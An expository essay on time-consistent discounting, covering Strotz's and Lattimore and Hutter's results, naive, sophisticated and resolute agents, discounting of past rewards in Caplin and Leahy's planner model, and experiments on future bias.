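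Strotz proved that if weights depend only on delay, an agent is sure to keep to its plan only under geometric discounting, where each further day of delay multiplies the weight by the same factor $\gamma$. To see why, let $\lambda(n)$ be the weight on a reward $n$ days away. On Monday, the weight of Wednesday relative to Tuesday is $\lambda(2)/\lambda(1)$. On Tuesday it is $\lambda(1)/\lambda(0)$. The agent is sure to keep to its plan, whatever the rewards on the two days, only if these ratios are equal. The same holds for any other two neighbouring days, so each weight must be the same fraction of the one before. With $\lambda(0)=1$, this gives $\lambda(n)=\gamma^n$.

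Strotz saw no reason why people should naturally discount like this. He supposed that most of us are born overvaluing whatever is near and learn as children to plan as if we discounted at a constant rate. *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* (Gan, Hennes and colleagues, 2023) cites a 1994 experiment in which people preferred $50 in three years and three weeks to $20 in three years, but preferred $20 now to $50 in three weeks.

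### Weights that change with age

Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *General Time Consistent Discounting*, drop the assumption that weights depend only on delay. Their agent can use a different list of weights at each age, as a child plans a few months ahead and an adult thinks about retirement. They call its weights time-consistent if, in every environment, the policies that are best by the weights of one time are also best by the weights of any other. They prove that this is so exactly when, for each time $t$, there is a positive number $\alpha_t$ such that

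$$w(s,t) = \alpha_t\, w(s,1) \quad \text{for all } s \ge t.$$

The agent's weights on the remaining dates must always be proportional to the weights it gave those dates at the start.

Proportional weights are enough, because they make the value of any plan for the remaining dates $\alpha_t$ times its value under the original weights. Multiplying every plan's value by the same positive number leaves the plans' order unchanged.

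To show that the weights must be proportional, Lattimore and Hutter construct a choice on which an agent with other weights changes its mind. They first deal with dates that have no weight at one time and some weight at another. If the remaining weights are not proportional, the ratio $w(b,\cdot)/w(a,\cdot)$ differs between time 1 and time $t$ for some two dates $a<b$. Suppose the agent can have either $r$ on date $a$ or 1 on date $b$. It prefers to wait if $r$ is below the ratio and to take $r$ if it is above. So if $r$ lies halfway between the two ratios, the agent prefers one option at time 1 and the other at time $t$. For the hyperbolic agent, the ratio of Wednesday's weight to Tuesday's is 2/3 on Monday and 1/2 on Tuesday. Halfway between them is 7/12, which is why the agent changed its mind when choosing between 7 and 12.

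The theorem doesn't restrict the weights an agent gives to past rewards. Lattimore and Hutter set the expected reward to zero for every date before the present, so those weights don't affect the calculation. An agent could give past rewards full weight or none, or change their weight daily, and still be time-consistent in this sense.

Any list of weights passes the test if the agent fixes it by date and keeps using it, so the weights need not be geometric. Suppose an agent gives day $s$ the weight $1/s^2$. On day 1 it cares a quarter as much about the next day as about the present one, but on day 10 it cares about 83% as much. It grows more patient and still keeps its plans, because on day 1 it already gave days 10 and 11 the same relative weights that it will use on day 10.

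Gan and colleagues describe an agent that fails the test even though it discounts geometrically at every moment. It can take a reward of 100 at step 3 or 110 at step 4. At step 0 its discount factor is 0.95, so the rewards are worth 85.7 and 89.6, and it plans to wait for the larger one. At step 1 its discount factor drops to 0.75, so they are worth 56.3 and 46.4, and it now prefers the smaller one. An agent whose patience changes with age can keep to its plans only if its earlier weights already allowed for the change.

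The theorem also assumes that the rewards stay fixed. *Separating Discounting from Changing Utility* (Webb, 2026) considers institutions that keep one schedule of discount rates while their officials change, each bringing different tastes. With a constant rate, successive officials will agree on how to weigh one period against another, but they may still reverse each other's plans because they disagree about which outcomes are good.

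An agent whose discount rate falls with delay may reverse its own plan as time passes. According to Webb, British guidance applies a rate of 3.5% to delays of up to 30 years and 3% to delays of 31 to 75 years. Suppose an official can secure a benefit of 100 in 40 years or 103.2 in 41. The 3% rate applies to the extra year, so the official prefers the later benefit. Twenty years later, the 3.5% rate applies, and a successor who follows the same schedule will prefer the earlier one. American guidance from 2023 sets a constant 2%, which avoids the reversal.

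### How much an agent can lose

Lattimore and Hutter give an example in which an agent earns nothing because it keeps changing its plan. The agent can take a prize once, and the prize is worth 1/2 on day 1, 2/3 on day 2, 3/4 on day 3 and so on. Each day, the agent counts that day's and the next day's rewards in full and ignores everything later. On day 1 it plans to wait and take 2/3 on day 2. On day 2 it sees that it could have 3/4 on day 3, so it waits again. It postpones taking the prize in the same way every day and never takes it.

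A geometric agent with $\gamma=0.9$ takes the prize on day 3, because waiting another day would add only 7% and this agent needs 11% to make up for the delay. Lattimore and Hutter point out that game-playing programs often search a fixed number of moves ahead, which gives them the same kind of weights as the agent that never collects. This seems to rarely cause serious trouble in practice, presumably because few games have rewards arranged like this.

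Small departures from proportional weights do little harm. Suppose that rewards and weights lie between 0 and 1, and that at each step the agent follows whichever plan is best by its current weights. Let $\Delta_k$ be the total change in its weights on the remaining dates between time $k$ and time $k+1$:

$$\Delta_k = \sum_{s\ge k+1} |w(s,k+1)-w(s,k)|.$$

Lattimore and Hutter prove that, by the weights it had at the start, the agent falls short of its original best plan by at most

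$$\varepsilon + \sum_{k=1}^{T-1}\Delta_k,$$

where $T$ is the first time from which no policy can be expected to earn more than $\varepsilon$ by those original weights. The rounding errors in a computer's discount factors are therefore harmless. So is a long but limited lookahead. If a geometric agent can see only $N$ steps ahead, its loss is at most $\gamma^N/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma=0.9$ and $N=50$ this is about 0.05, when the most it could ever earn is 10.

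The bound doesn't help the agent with the growing prize. Each day, the weight on the day after tomorrow jumps from 0 to 1, and the bound comes to 2, which is the most any two days could pay. A tighter general bound is also unlikely, because Lattimore and Hutter construct cases in which the loss comes arbitrarily close to their bound. In these cases the agent gives no weight to the present step. It always moves on, planning to start a slightly better stream of rewards at the next step, and ends up with almost nothing.

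### Dealing with one's later selves

An agent that can foresee its own change of mind can respond in several ways. Lattimore and Hutter compare some of them in an example with three periods. In period 1 the agent weights rewards in the three periods by (2, 1, 2). In period 2 it will weight rewards in periods 2 and 3 by (3, 1). In period 1 it can take a reward of 4 and get nothing more, or take 1 and choose again in period 2. If it chooses again, it can take 3 in period 2 and get nothing more, or take 1 in period 2 and 3 in period 3.

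| Rewards in periods 1, 2, 3 | Value in period 1 | Value of the remainder in period 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 0, 0 | 8 | 0 |
| 1, 3, 0 | 5 | 9 |
| 1, 1, 3 | 9 | 6 |

In period 1 the best plan is 1, 1, 3, but in period 2 the agent would abandon it and take the 3. A naive agent doesn't foresee this, so it starts the plan worth 9 and ends up with rewards it valued at only 5. A sophisticated agent works backward from the last choice, sees that it would not carry out the best plan, and takes the 4 instead, which is worth 8. Strotz calls this consistent planning, which means choosing the best plan among those the agent will follow.

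The agent could do better by binding itself. Removing the 3 from its options in period 2 would raise its value from 8 to 9, so it would give up as much as half a unit of its first reward to do this. Strotz thought that people bind themselves all the time. He chose to receive his salary over twelve months instead of nine, although he could have earned interest on the money. He thought people don't bind themselves more because they are unsure what they will want and what opportunities will come up, so they are also willing to give something up to keep their options open.

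A resolute agent carries out its original plan even though nothing forces it to. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting*, compare it with naive and sophisticated agents using the example of a gym. Joining gives a reward of $-1$, exercising at the next step gives $-16$, and the benefits at the step after that give $30$. The agent discounts hyperbolically, so a reward $n$ steps away has weight $1/(1+n)$. At the start, the whole plan is worth $-1-8+10=1$, which is better than going home for 0. Once the agent has joined, exercising is worth $-16+15=-1$, so going home is better. The resolute agent joins and exercises, the naive agent joins and goes home, and the sophisticated agent never joins.

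Skalse and Abate prove that the three types have the same optimal policies under geometric discounting. With other kinds of discounting, a resolute agent may need to know the time as well as its situation, because its original plan may call for different actions in the same situation at different times.

A sophisticated agent's choice can depend on a reward that it never collects. Lattimore and Hutter show this by lowering the tempting 3 in period 2 of the three-period example to 1. The agent would now keep to its plan in period 2, so in period 1 it takes the 1 instead of the 4. But the rewards 4, 0, 0 and 1, 1, 3 were both available in the original example, where the agent chose 4, 0, 0. No fixed list of weights could rank them differently in the two examples, so a sophisticated agent may not be maximising any weighted sum of rewards.

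It can also be unclear what a sophisticated agent should do. We can treat the agent's selves at different times as players in a game. An equilibrium is then a policy that no self could improve on by changing only its own action. Lattimore and Hutter prove that at least one equilibrium exists when the agent has finitely many actions and distant rewards matter little enough. The two-step agent with the growing prize has two equilibria. In one, it would take the prize on odd days and wait on even days, so it gets 1/2 on day 1. In the other, it would wait on odd days and take the prize on even days, so it gets 2/3 on day 2.

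Lattimore and Hutter suggest that the self on day 1 could choose the better equilibrium, since it moves first. But the self on day 2 could reason the same way. It would rather go back to the odd-day equilibrium and get 3/4 on day 3. If every self reasons like this, the agent never takes the prize, just like a naive agent. Lattimore and Hutter see the lack of a unique equilibrium as another reason to give agents consistent weights.

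Equilibria can also be hard to compute. Gan and colleagues show how to construct one for an agent whose discount factor changes with age, provided that the factor approaches a limit outside a set of exceptional values. But they prove that deciding whether some equilibrium begins with a given action is EXPTIME-hard, so the time required can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. *The Revealed Preference Theory of Changing Tastes* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2005) shows that consistent planning may not be well defined if the agent has infinitely many options.

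### Objectives with different discount rates

An agent can have this problem even if it discounts each thing it wants geometrically. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) describes an agent that must choose each day between work and play. A day's work gives a reward of 0.3, with a discount factor of 0.9, and a day's play gives 0.5, with a discount factor of 0.5. The agent adds the two values together.

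Today, the agent values playing today at 0.5 and working today at 0.3. It values playing tomorrow at 0.25 and working tomorrow at 0.27, so it plans to play once and then work forever. This plan is worth 3.2, compared with 3 for working every day. But when tomorrow comes, the agent values playing that day at 0.5 and working at 0.3, so it plays again. It puts off work in this way every day and ends up playing forever, which it valued at only 1 at the start.

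Lattimore and Hutter's theorem explains what has gone wrong. After one day, the agent's weights on future play have doubled, while its weights on future work are only 1.11 times what they were. Each set of weights is proportional to the original, but to keep to its plan the agent would need the same multiplier for both.

Pitis proves that if objectives can have different discount factors, a preference that combines them cannot depend only on the agent's present state and what lies ahead, given three conditions. Each objective and the combined preference must satisfy the axioms of expected utility and be dynamically consistent. Every objective must have some influence on the combined preference. The combined preference must also be indifferent between two prospects whenever all the objectives are.

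The proof uses two policies that are equally good under one objective but not under the other. The combined preference between them then depends only on the second objective, so it must discount at that objective's rate. Swapping the objectives shows that it must also discount at the first objective's rate, which is impossible unless the two rates are equal.

Pitis solves this by letting the combined reward depend on history. At each step, the agent multiplies the weight of each objective by that objective's discount factor. On day 2, play has a weight of 0.5 and work a weight of 0.9. A day's play is then worth 0.25 and a day's work 0.27, so the agent works, as it planned. The agent only has to remember one extra number for each objective, rather than its whole history.

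Armstrong (2017), in *Resolving human inconsistency in a simple model*, calls this kind of remedy freezing the reward. He models a person who has one long-term and one short-term source of reward, discounts the short-term one faster, and starts discounting afresh at every turn. Freezing her reward makes her keep using today's weights at every later time. Unlike binding, freezing leaves her later options open and changes what she wants, so she keeps to the plan willingly.

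Armstrong worries that the short-term reward soon stops mattering. With Pitis's numbers, after ten days play has only about 0.3% of its original weight relative to work. If someone enjoys food and rest mainly when they are close at hand, that enjoyment gives her almost no reason to act once her weights are frozen. Armstrong considers giving both rewards the same discount factor instead, but then short-term pleasures may count for far more in her long-term plans than they ever did. He also suggests a new reward function that reproduces the way she typically lives, including her indulgences, but lets her live that way more efficiently.

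Vanessa Kosoy, commenting on Armstrong's post, defends freezing as right by definition, because an agent that had to design a new agent now would pass on its current goals. This is plausible as a claim about what an agent would do if it could. But by the same argument, an agent that waited until tomorrow should freeze tomorrow's weights. The argument favours whichever self acts first, without showing why that self's weights should apply to all the others.

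To address this problem, Pitis proposes a compromise in which the influence of earlier selves gradually fades. In one example, the agent slowly comes to value an occasional day of play. If the influence of the past fades by 2% a step, the agent plays once, works for 50 steps and then plays every tenth step. By the agent's original weights, this plan is worth 3.198, compared with a maximum of 3.2. If earlier selves have no influence, the agent gets 2.635. The original self loses so little because it hardly cares about anything 50 steps away.

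### Does rationality require an agent to keep its plans?

Strotz wrote that "the individual over time is an infinity of individuals." Hedden's *Time-Slice Rationality* defends a theory of rationality in this spirit. On this theory, what you ought to believe now doesn't depend directly on what you believed before, and you should treat your beliefs about your own past and future attitudes the same way as your beliefs about other people's attitudes.

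Hedden compares a physicist who changes his favourite interpretation of quantum mechanics several times a day with a conference of physicists who all favour different ones. Only the fickle physicist seems irrational. Hedden argues that this is because the physicists at the conference have different evidence, while the fickle physicist has the same evidence all day. On his view, rationality would require the physicists at the conference to agree too if they all had the same evidence.

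One of Hedden's arguments comes from puzzles about personal identity. Suppose a machine destroys a woman's body in New York and creates one exact copy in Los Angeles and another in San Francisco. We can work out what each copy should believe from the evidence she has, without first deciding whether she is the same person as the original. Hedden also argues that being rational means thinking sensibly given your own perspective, which consists of your present mental state.

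The paper is about belief, but *Against dynamic consistency* (DiGiovanni) uses the same view to question whether rationality requires dynamic consistency. If the view is right, an agent that drops its plan because its weights have changed has made no mistake. The agent that never takes the growing prize can still be irrational under this view. After putting it off a hundred times, the agent has excellent evidence that it won't take the prize tomorrow either, so it would be irrational to believe today that it will.

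Several philosophers argue that some rational requirements do apply across time. Hlobil (2015), in *There Are Diachronic Norms of Rationality*, cites the norms that govern reasoning. Podgorski (2016), in *A Reply to the Synchronist*, argues that norms of this kind apply to mental processes and that Hedden's arguments do not undermine them. Hedden replied in *Mental Processes and Synchronicity* (2016) that there may be rules for reasoning, but only because following them tends to give people better attitudes at particular moments.

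Plans are a harder case for Hedden because many goals take a long time to achieve. A review of his book *Reasons without Persons* gives the example of a bachelor's degree, which requires a student to choose a subject and stay committed to it. *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) argues for at least one requirement across time, that people fill in the details of plans they have made only in outline.

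In the three-period example, the sophisticated agent takes the 4, although the rewards 1, 1, 3 would have been better by both sets of weights (9 against 8 in period 1, and 6 against 0 for what remains in period 2). An agent that could rely on itself to keep the plan would therefore do better at both times. Hedden could reply that two people who couldn't trust each other would do just as badly without either being irrational. The example does give the agent a good reason in period 1 to become an agent that keeps its plans, if it can. It is much less clear that the example gives the agent a reason to keep the plan in period 2, because by then it has already taken the 1, and it values the 3 at 9 and the rest of the plan at only 6.

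## What changes if an agent gives past rewards less weight?

Lattimore and Hutter's condition for keeping a plan depends only on future rewards. Two agents can therefore follow the same plan to the end but disagree about whether it was good, because they weigh its past rewards differently.

Suppose an agent discounts geometrically with a factor of 0.9, so it always keeps its plans. It can have a reward of 10 at time 1 or 11 at time 2. At time 1 these are worth 10 and 9.9, so it takes the 10. At time 2 it can no longer choose, but which reward it would rather have had depends on how much weight it gives to past rewards. It might count them in full, or not at all. It might discount them by distance, as it does future rewards, so that a reward $n$ steps ago has weight $0.9^n$. Or it might extend its forward rule backward, dividing the weight by 0.9 for each step earlier, so that a reward $n$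 steps ago has weight $0.9^{-n}$, which is more than 1.

| Treatment of the past | The 10, judged at time 2 | The 11, judged at time 2 | Preference at time 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full weight | 10 | 11 | 11 |
| No weight | 0 | 11 | 11 |
| Two-way discounting | 9 | 11 | 11 |
| Backward extension | 11.1 | 11 | 10 |

Only the agent that uses the backward extension is still content with its choice. The others do what they planned and then wish they had done something else. *The Social Discount Rate* (Caplin and Leahy, 2000) calls this retrospective time inconsistency, to distinguish it from the kind Strotz studied, in which the agent abandons its plan.

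The regret runs in one direction. Let $\beta$ be the forward discount factor and $\delta$ the factor for each step into the past. At time 1 the agent takes $x$ now over $y$ at the next step if $x > \beta y$. At time 2 it is glad it did so only if $\delta x > y$. It therefore regrets its choice whenever

$$\beta y < x < y/\delta.$$

With $y=11$ and two-way discounting, the agent regrets taking any $x$ between 9.9 and 12.2. If it gives past rewards no weight, it regrets taking any $x$ above 9.9, so an agent that took 1,000 at time 1 would wish at time 2 that it had waited for 11. The agent never regrets waiting as long as $\delta$ is below $1/\beta$. Regret disappears entirely only when $\delta = 1/\beta$.

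### Consistent evaluation

An agent's evaluation is consistent if its selves at different times rank whole reward sequences alike, past terms included. The weights must then satisfy the same proportionality condition as before, but for every date instead of only the remaining ones:

$$w(s,t) = \alpha_t\, w(s,1) \quad \text{for all } s.$$

If the agent starts with $w(s,1)=\beta^{s-1}$ and always gives the present a weight of 1, then $\alpha_t = \beta^{-(t-1)}$ and $w(s,t)=\beta^{s-t}$. The exponent is negative for past dates, so an agent that discounts the future geometrically must give past rewards a weight above 1 to evaluate consistently.

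Caplin and Leahy find this hard to accept, because a thirty-year-old would care more about an apple she ate at age three than about one she could eat today. With a discount factor of 0.9 a year, the old apple would matter as much to her as 17 of today's apples when she is 30 and about 406 when she is 60. They point out that economics textbooks implicitly assume this when they treat a person's preferences over lifetime consumption as fixed.

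The assumption looks less odd if we rescale the weights. An agent that kept using its weights from time 1 would compare 10 with 9.9 at both times, and would always rank options as the backward extension does. Such an agent judges its whole life from the standpoint it had at the start, and doesn't value its early rewards more as it ages. But it is unclear why a sixty-year-old should judge her life as she would have in infancy. An agent that doesn't discount avoids this problem, because with $\beta=1$ the backward extension is the same as giving past rewards full weight.

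### Caplin and Leahy's patient planner

Caplin and Leahy think people discount the past much as they discount the future. Most of us would rather have finished an unpleasant task last week than have to do it this evening. *Is Discounting for Tense Rational* notes that many philosophers call this preference future bias. Caplin and Leahy also compare forgetting with death. People may discount distant future pleasures because they might not live to enjoy them, and past pleasures because they no longer remember them.

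If Caplin and Leahy are right, a person's preferences over her life change as she ages, even if she keeps all her plans. They treat her self at each time as a separate person and imagine a planner who maximises a weighted sum of the selves' values. In the two-step example with two-way discounting, the reward of 10 is worth 10 to the first self and 9 to the second, while the reward of 11 is worth 9.9 to the first and 11 to the second. A planner who weights both selves equally picks the 11, because its total value is 20.9, compared with 19 for the 10. The planner would pick the 10 only if the first self had more than 95% of the weight.

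If the agent switches from the 10 to the 11, the first self loses 0.1 and the second gains 2. Both options are therefore Pareto optimal, meaning that no available change would help one self without harming another. Economists who judge a policy by people's own choices usually give the first self all the weight, which Caplin and Leahy call a "dictatorship of the present."

To generalise, let $a_s$ be the planner's weight on the self at time $s$. The planner's total weight on a reward at time $t$ is

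$$q_t = \sum_{s<t} a_s\beta^{t-s} + a_t + \sum_{s>t} a_s\delta^{s-t}.$$

The first sum comes from earlier selves looking forward and the last from later selves looking back. Caplin and Leahy prove that if $\delta < 1/\beta$ and the planner gives any weight to selves after $t$, then $q_{t+1}/q_t$ is greater than $\beta$. Selves up to time $t$ value a reward at $t+1$ at $\beta$ times an equal reward at $t$, while selves after $t$ value it at $1/\delta$ times the reward at $t$, which is more than $\beta$ times. Any mixture of the two is also more than $\beta$, so the planner is more patient than the person was when she chose.

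Here are the planner's weights for three periods, with $\beta=0.9$ and equal weight on each self.

| How the selves treat the past | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backward extension | 3.35 | 3.01 | 2.71 |
| Full weight | 3.00 | 2.90 | 2.71 |
| Two-way discounting | 2.71 | 2.80 | 2.71 |
| No weight | 1.00 | 1.90 | 2.71 |

The less the selves care about the past, the more the planner favours the future. With two-way discounting, the middle period counts most because it is closest on average to the three selves.

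Caplin and Leahy show that, with a discount factor of 0.95 a year and no last period, the planner stops discounting altogether if it gives each later self only a twentieth of the present self's weight. This planner would also keep to its plan if, at each date, it stopped counting past selves and planned again.

Caliendo and Findley (2016), in *Dynamic Consistency and Regret*, estimate how much discounting the past could matter for retirement saving. They model a person who works from 25 to 65, dies at 80, discounts the future at 2% a year and carries out her savings plan exactly. If she discounts the past at the same rate, at 65 she wishes she had saved three times as much. If she gives the past full weight, she wishes she had saved about twice as much. If she discounts both past and future, a planner who gave equal weight to her selves at every age would have her save about twice as much.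 If she gives the past no weight, at 65 she wishes she had consumed nothing before retirement, which is a reason to doubt that people judge their lives this way.

A planner could subsidise saving to make people save more, as Caplin and Leahy suggest. Caliendo and Findley note that simply moving a person's income from one date to another wouldn't help if she can borrow freely, because she would undo the transfer and consume as she had planned.

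Caplin and Leahy (2023), in *Missing Participants, Missing Markets, and the Social Discount Rate*, explain why the argument is stronger for one person's selves over time than for generations. A government can help people born later more by taking from the old and giving to the young at each date than by investing in a low-return project, because these transfers in effect earn the market return. It can't make such transfers between one person's selves, because they never exist at the same time, so it can help her later selves only by saving or investing. Caplin and Leahy stress that a low-return project is still not a Pareto improvement, because it makes her present self worse off.

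### Memory and concern for future selves

Caplin and Leahy's agent discounts the past, but this never affects its choices. In the model Ray, Vellodi and Wang propose in *Past and Future* (2024), discounting the past can affect choices. A person's wellbeing at each moment includes both her present consumption and her memory of past consumption. She cares about her wellbeing now and the wellbeing she expects her future selves to have, so she has a reason to avoid choices they will regret.

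Memory alone doesn't make her inconsistent. Suppose a reward adds its full amount to her wellbeing on the day, 0.9 of it the next day, 0.81 the day after, and so on forever. If she weights the wellbeing of her self $n$ days ahead by $0.9^n$, each unit of reward today has a total weight of

$$1 + 0.81 + 0.81^2 + \cdots = 5.26.$$

A unit of reward tomorrow has 0.9 times this weight, and a unit the day after has 0.9 times tomorrow's weight. Her weights on rewards are still geometric, so she keeps her plans.

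But suppose she counts her present wellbeing in full and halves the weight on every future self. A unit of reward now has a weight of 3.13 today, 2.37 tomorrow and 2.13 the day after. The weight falls by 24% from today to tomorrow, but only by 10% from tomorrow to the day after. If she is offered 10 units tomorrow or 12 the day after, she plans to wait for the 12, which have a weighted value of 25.6 against 23.7 for the 10. When tomorrow comes, she takes the 10, because their weighted value is now 31.3 against 28.4 for the 12. This reversal is an example of present bias, one of the patterns that Ray and colleagues try to explain.

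Without memory, tomorrow's reward would count only 0.45 times as much as today's, so memory makes her bias milder. This happens because part of the value of today's reward comes from future selves who will remember it, and she halves that part just as she halves the value of tomorrow's reward.

We can find the exact condition for her to keep her plans when her weights depend only on delay and her life has no fixed end. Let $\lambda(n)$ be her weight on the wellbeing of the self $n$ days ahead, $\Lambda(n)$ her total weight on a reward that arrives then, and $\delta$ the fraction of a memory that survives each day. Then

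$$\Lambda(n) = \lambda(n) + \delta\,\Lambda(n+1),$$

because the self on that day enjoys the reward and later selves remember it. If $\Lambda$ is geometric, this equation makes $\lambda$ geometric too, and the converse also holds. She is therefore sure to keep her plans only if she discounts her future selves geometrically.

*Backward Discounting (Ray, Vellodi and Wang, 2017)*, an earlier draft, analyses a version in which each self discounts in both directions and the person gives extra weight to one special future self. This might be her self at retirement, or a "shadow parent", an older role model whose outlook she has absorbed. In slides from the following year, Ray, Vellodi and Wang (2018), also titled *Backward Discounting*, simplify this to two selves. The person gives weight $\alpha$ to her present self and $1-\alpha$ to her self at retirement, time $T$. With a factor of 0.9 per step,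 her weight at time $t$ on a reward at time $s$, up to retirement, is

$$d(t,s) = \alpha\,0.9^{\,s-t} + (1-\alpha)\,0.9^{\,T-s}.$$

Before retirement, the first term falls as $s$ gets later because $s is further in the present self's future, while the second rises because the retired self gives more weight to recent rewards. After retirement, $s$ is in the future for both selves, so both terms fall by a tenth per step.

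Suppose she retires on day 11 and weights the two selves equally. The table shows how much a unit on the later of two days counts relative to a unit on the earlier day.

| Pair of days | Judged on day 1 | Judged on the earlier day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.955 | 0.955 |
| 5 and 6 | 0.994 | 0.973 |
| 8 and 9 | 1.027 | 0.989 |
| 10 and 11 | 1.048 | 1.000 |
| 11 and 12 | 0.900 | 0.900 |

On day 1 she prefers 10.2 on day 6 to 10 on day 5 (6.02 against 5.94), but on day 5 she takes the 10 (7.66 against 7.60). On day 1 her present self's weights on days 5 and 6 are small, so its preference for the earlier day is weak enough for her retired self's preference for the later day to almost cancel it. By day 5 her present self's weights have risen to 1 and 0.9, while her retired self's haven't changed.

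Hyperbolic discounting also produces reversals like this, but a hyperbolic discounter is equally impatient about immediate choices at every age. In the two-self model, the agent grows more patient about immediate choices until she retires, then abruptly becomes less patient. On day 1 she also values rewards on days 9, 10 and 11 more than equal rewards a day earlier, so she plans to make real sacrifices shortly before retirement. When those days arrive, she is less willing to make them than she expected.

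Ray and colleagues cite a Danish study whose estimated annual discount rates were 28.7% for people under 29, 25.1% for people in their forties, 30.0% for people over 50 and 38.7% for the retired. A British study also found that the middle-aged were the most patient. These results fit the model, but they also fit another model that Ray and colleagues mention, which is based on the risk of death and declining fertility and produces the same age pattern without discounting the past.

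The model also predicts more saving. In one calculation, a 30-year-old saves 34% of her income if she cares only about her present self's forward-looking preferences, and 47% if she gives half the weight to a self aged 65. This assumes that she is sophisticated, meaning she knows her middle-aged selves would not save as much as she'd like. Her largest increase in saving relative to the standard model therefore comes at the start, whereas a naive person might plan to do most of her extra saving in middle age.

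### Can anyone infer a past weight from behaviour?

All four agents in the 10-or-11 example take the 10, so we can't infer their past weights from their choices. The published version of Caplin and Leahy's argument, *The Social Discount Rate* (2004), concludes that using the market interest rate for social investments "rests on faith, not on logic". Using that rate is justified only if people's preferences over past choices also stay fixed. People's behaviour can't show that these preferences stay fixed or that people discount the past, so anyone who attributes a past weight to them, including $1/\beta$, needs other evidence.

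Choices in the two-self model don't alone show a person's attitude to past rewards. The retired self's view of the past affects those choices, but only through weights that rise as retirement approaches. A person who had no attitude to past rewards, but cared more about having rewards near retirement, could make the same choices.

We could instead study people who act for someone else and expect that person to judge them later. Caplin and Leahy suggest studying how politicians' votes change as an election approaches. Ray and colleagues give the example of an employer who writes a reference for a departing business manager. If the employer cares most about recent results, the manager has a reason to deliver more near the end. But recent results may be the best evidence of how the manager will perform in the next job, so the employer could give them more weight in the reference while caring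 equally about all the income received.

Another difficulty is that someone who values a past holiday may really value the memories she will go on enjoying, as Shardlow, Lee and colleagues (2025) discuss in *Discounting past experience and the utility of memory*. In the notation used here, the pleasure of remembering on a given day is a reward dated that day, so it is part of her remaining reward if it is still to come. She could have this pleasure even with a past weight of zero, and unlike a pure past weight, it can affect her choices. Cosaert and Potoms (2024) find that people who enjoy memories and anticipation will spread memorable goods unevenly over time. Such a pattern would be evidence that people value memories, but not of the weight they give to the past experience itself.

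Reports of regret can help distinguish hyperbolic from two-way discounting if we also know what the person planned. Caliendo and Findley argue that regret about saving too little is compatible with ordinary geometric discounting, so regret alone doesn't show that people discount hyperbolically. The hyperbolic model fits better if someone meant to save more but kept putting it off. Two-way discounting fits someone who saved exactly what she intended and still wishes she had saved more, as long as she hasn't learned something new, such as that she will live longer than she expected.

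### Should later selves have a say?

Even if people discount the past, it doesn't follow that a planner should act on that preference. Caplin and Leahy's main argument is that the present self has no special authority. Economists don't let one person dictate how goods are divided between people at one time, so they shouldn't let one of a person's selves dictate to the others. A defender of the present self can reply that it counts later selves' rewards, though at a discount, and that it is the only self that can make the choice.

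This reply shows that someone has to decide now, but not that the decision is best for the person's life as a whole. The agent in the example doesn't learn from its regret. At time 2 it wishes it had waited for the 11, but if it is then offered 10 at once or 11 at time 3, it takes the 10 again. Its choice and its regret both depend on when it is judging, not on any discovery about how good the rewards are.

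How much the later selves' regret should count depends on what their values measure. Caplin and Leahy describe two interpretations, which they trace to the economists William Stanley Jevons and Paul Samuelson. On the Jevonian view, a self's value is the pleasure it feels at its own date, including the pleasures of memory and anticipation. One meal can then please several selves, and a planner who counts it several times is counting real pleasures. On the Samuelsonian view, only present consumption gives pleasure, and a self's value is its opinion about how to weigh pleasures at different dates.

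The planner's weights are harder to justify on the Samuelsonian view. If the selves don't care about the past, a planner who counts them equally weights a pleasure in period 3 2.71 times as heavily as an equal one in period 1, even though the two felt the same to the selves who had them. The weights differ because two later selves disregard the first pleasure, while two earlier selves looked forward to the last. Daniel Kahneman, Peter Wakker and Rakesh Sarin argue that a planner should ignore how selves regard past and future pleasures and consider only the pleasures themselves. Caplin and Leahy object that social choice would then have no connection to how people choose for themselves.

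A planner who followed Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin would give every reward full weight and still prefer the 11 to the 10. So the case for being more patient than the person who chose doesn't require anyone to discount the past. Past discounting is needed only for the further claim that a planner should sometimes favour later rewards over equal earlier ones. That claim is convincing if later selves miss out on something when the reward comes early, such as the pleasure of a fresh memory. If they merely care less about a reward because it is over, their preference seems no better a guide for the planner than the first self's impatience.

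## Do people give past rewards less weight?

Choices about the future don't reveal how people weigh the past, so researchers have asked people about events that may already have happened to them. If someone would rather have a pain in the past than the same pain in the future, her past weight seems to be below 1, but we can't tell how far below. We learn more by asking her to compare a large past pain with a small future one. If she adds pains up and prefers ten past pains to one future pain of the same kind, she must give each past pain less than a tenth of the weight of the future one. Researchers can also ask her to price the same event in the past and in the future.

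### Equal events

Wheeler (2016), in *Preference for Past Pain*, asked 151 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to imagine a safe but somewhat painful two-hour operation that either had happened yesterday or would happen tomorrow. Yesterday was preferred by 89% and tomorrow by 3%, while 8% were indifferent. Nearly all their explanations were about having the operation over with.

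People show the same future bias about pleasures. Preston Greene, Andrew Latham, Kristie Miller and James Norton measured the bias on a scale from 1 to 7, where answers above 4 favour past pains or future pleasures. When the past and future events were equal, the average answer was 5.42 for pains and 5.21 for pleasures. The bias also extends to events that people don't directly experience. In *Is Future Bias just a Manifestation of the Temporal Value Asymmetry?*, the same team found it for receiving a community service award and for having embarrassing photos released.

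People with these preferences don't have to accept more pain or less pleasure, because the total is the same either way. Someone who gave past and future almost equal weight could still use the date to break a tie.

### Larger past events against smaller future ones

*On Preferring that Overall, Things are Worse* (Greene, Latham and colleagues, 2021) tested whether the bias survives when it means preferring a worse life overall. Participants imagined being an astronaut halfway through a ten-year voyage, with a machine that usually serves bland food. The astronaut wakes up unable to remember whether the machine has already served her most disliked meal ten times or will serve it once, tomorrow. Other participants read the same story about a favourite meal. The researchers recruited 522 people online and analysed the answers of the 302 who followed the instructions and passed a comprehension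 check.

For the disliked meal, 62.5% preferred ten in the past and 18% preferred one in the future. For the favourite meal, 66% preferred ten in the past and only 13% preferred one in the future. So most people accepted more disliked meals overall to have them in the past, but most didn't accept fewer favourite meals overall to have one in the future.

With a smaller ratio, however, Greene, Latham and colleagues (2022) found in *How Much Do We Discount Past Pleasures?* that people still prefer a future pleasure to a somewhat larger past one. *Bias Towards the Future*, a survey of this research, reports that most participants preferred one future pleasure to two past ones.

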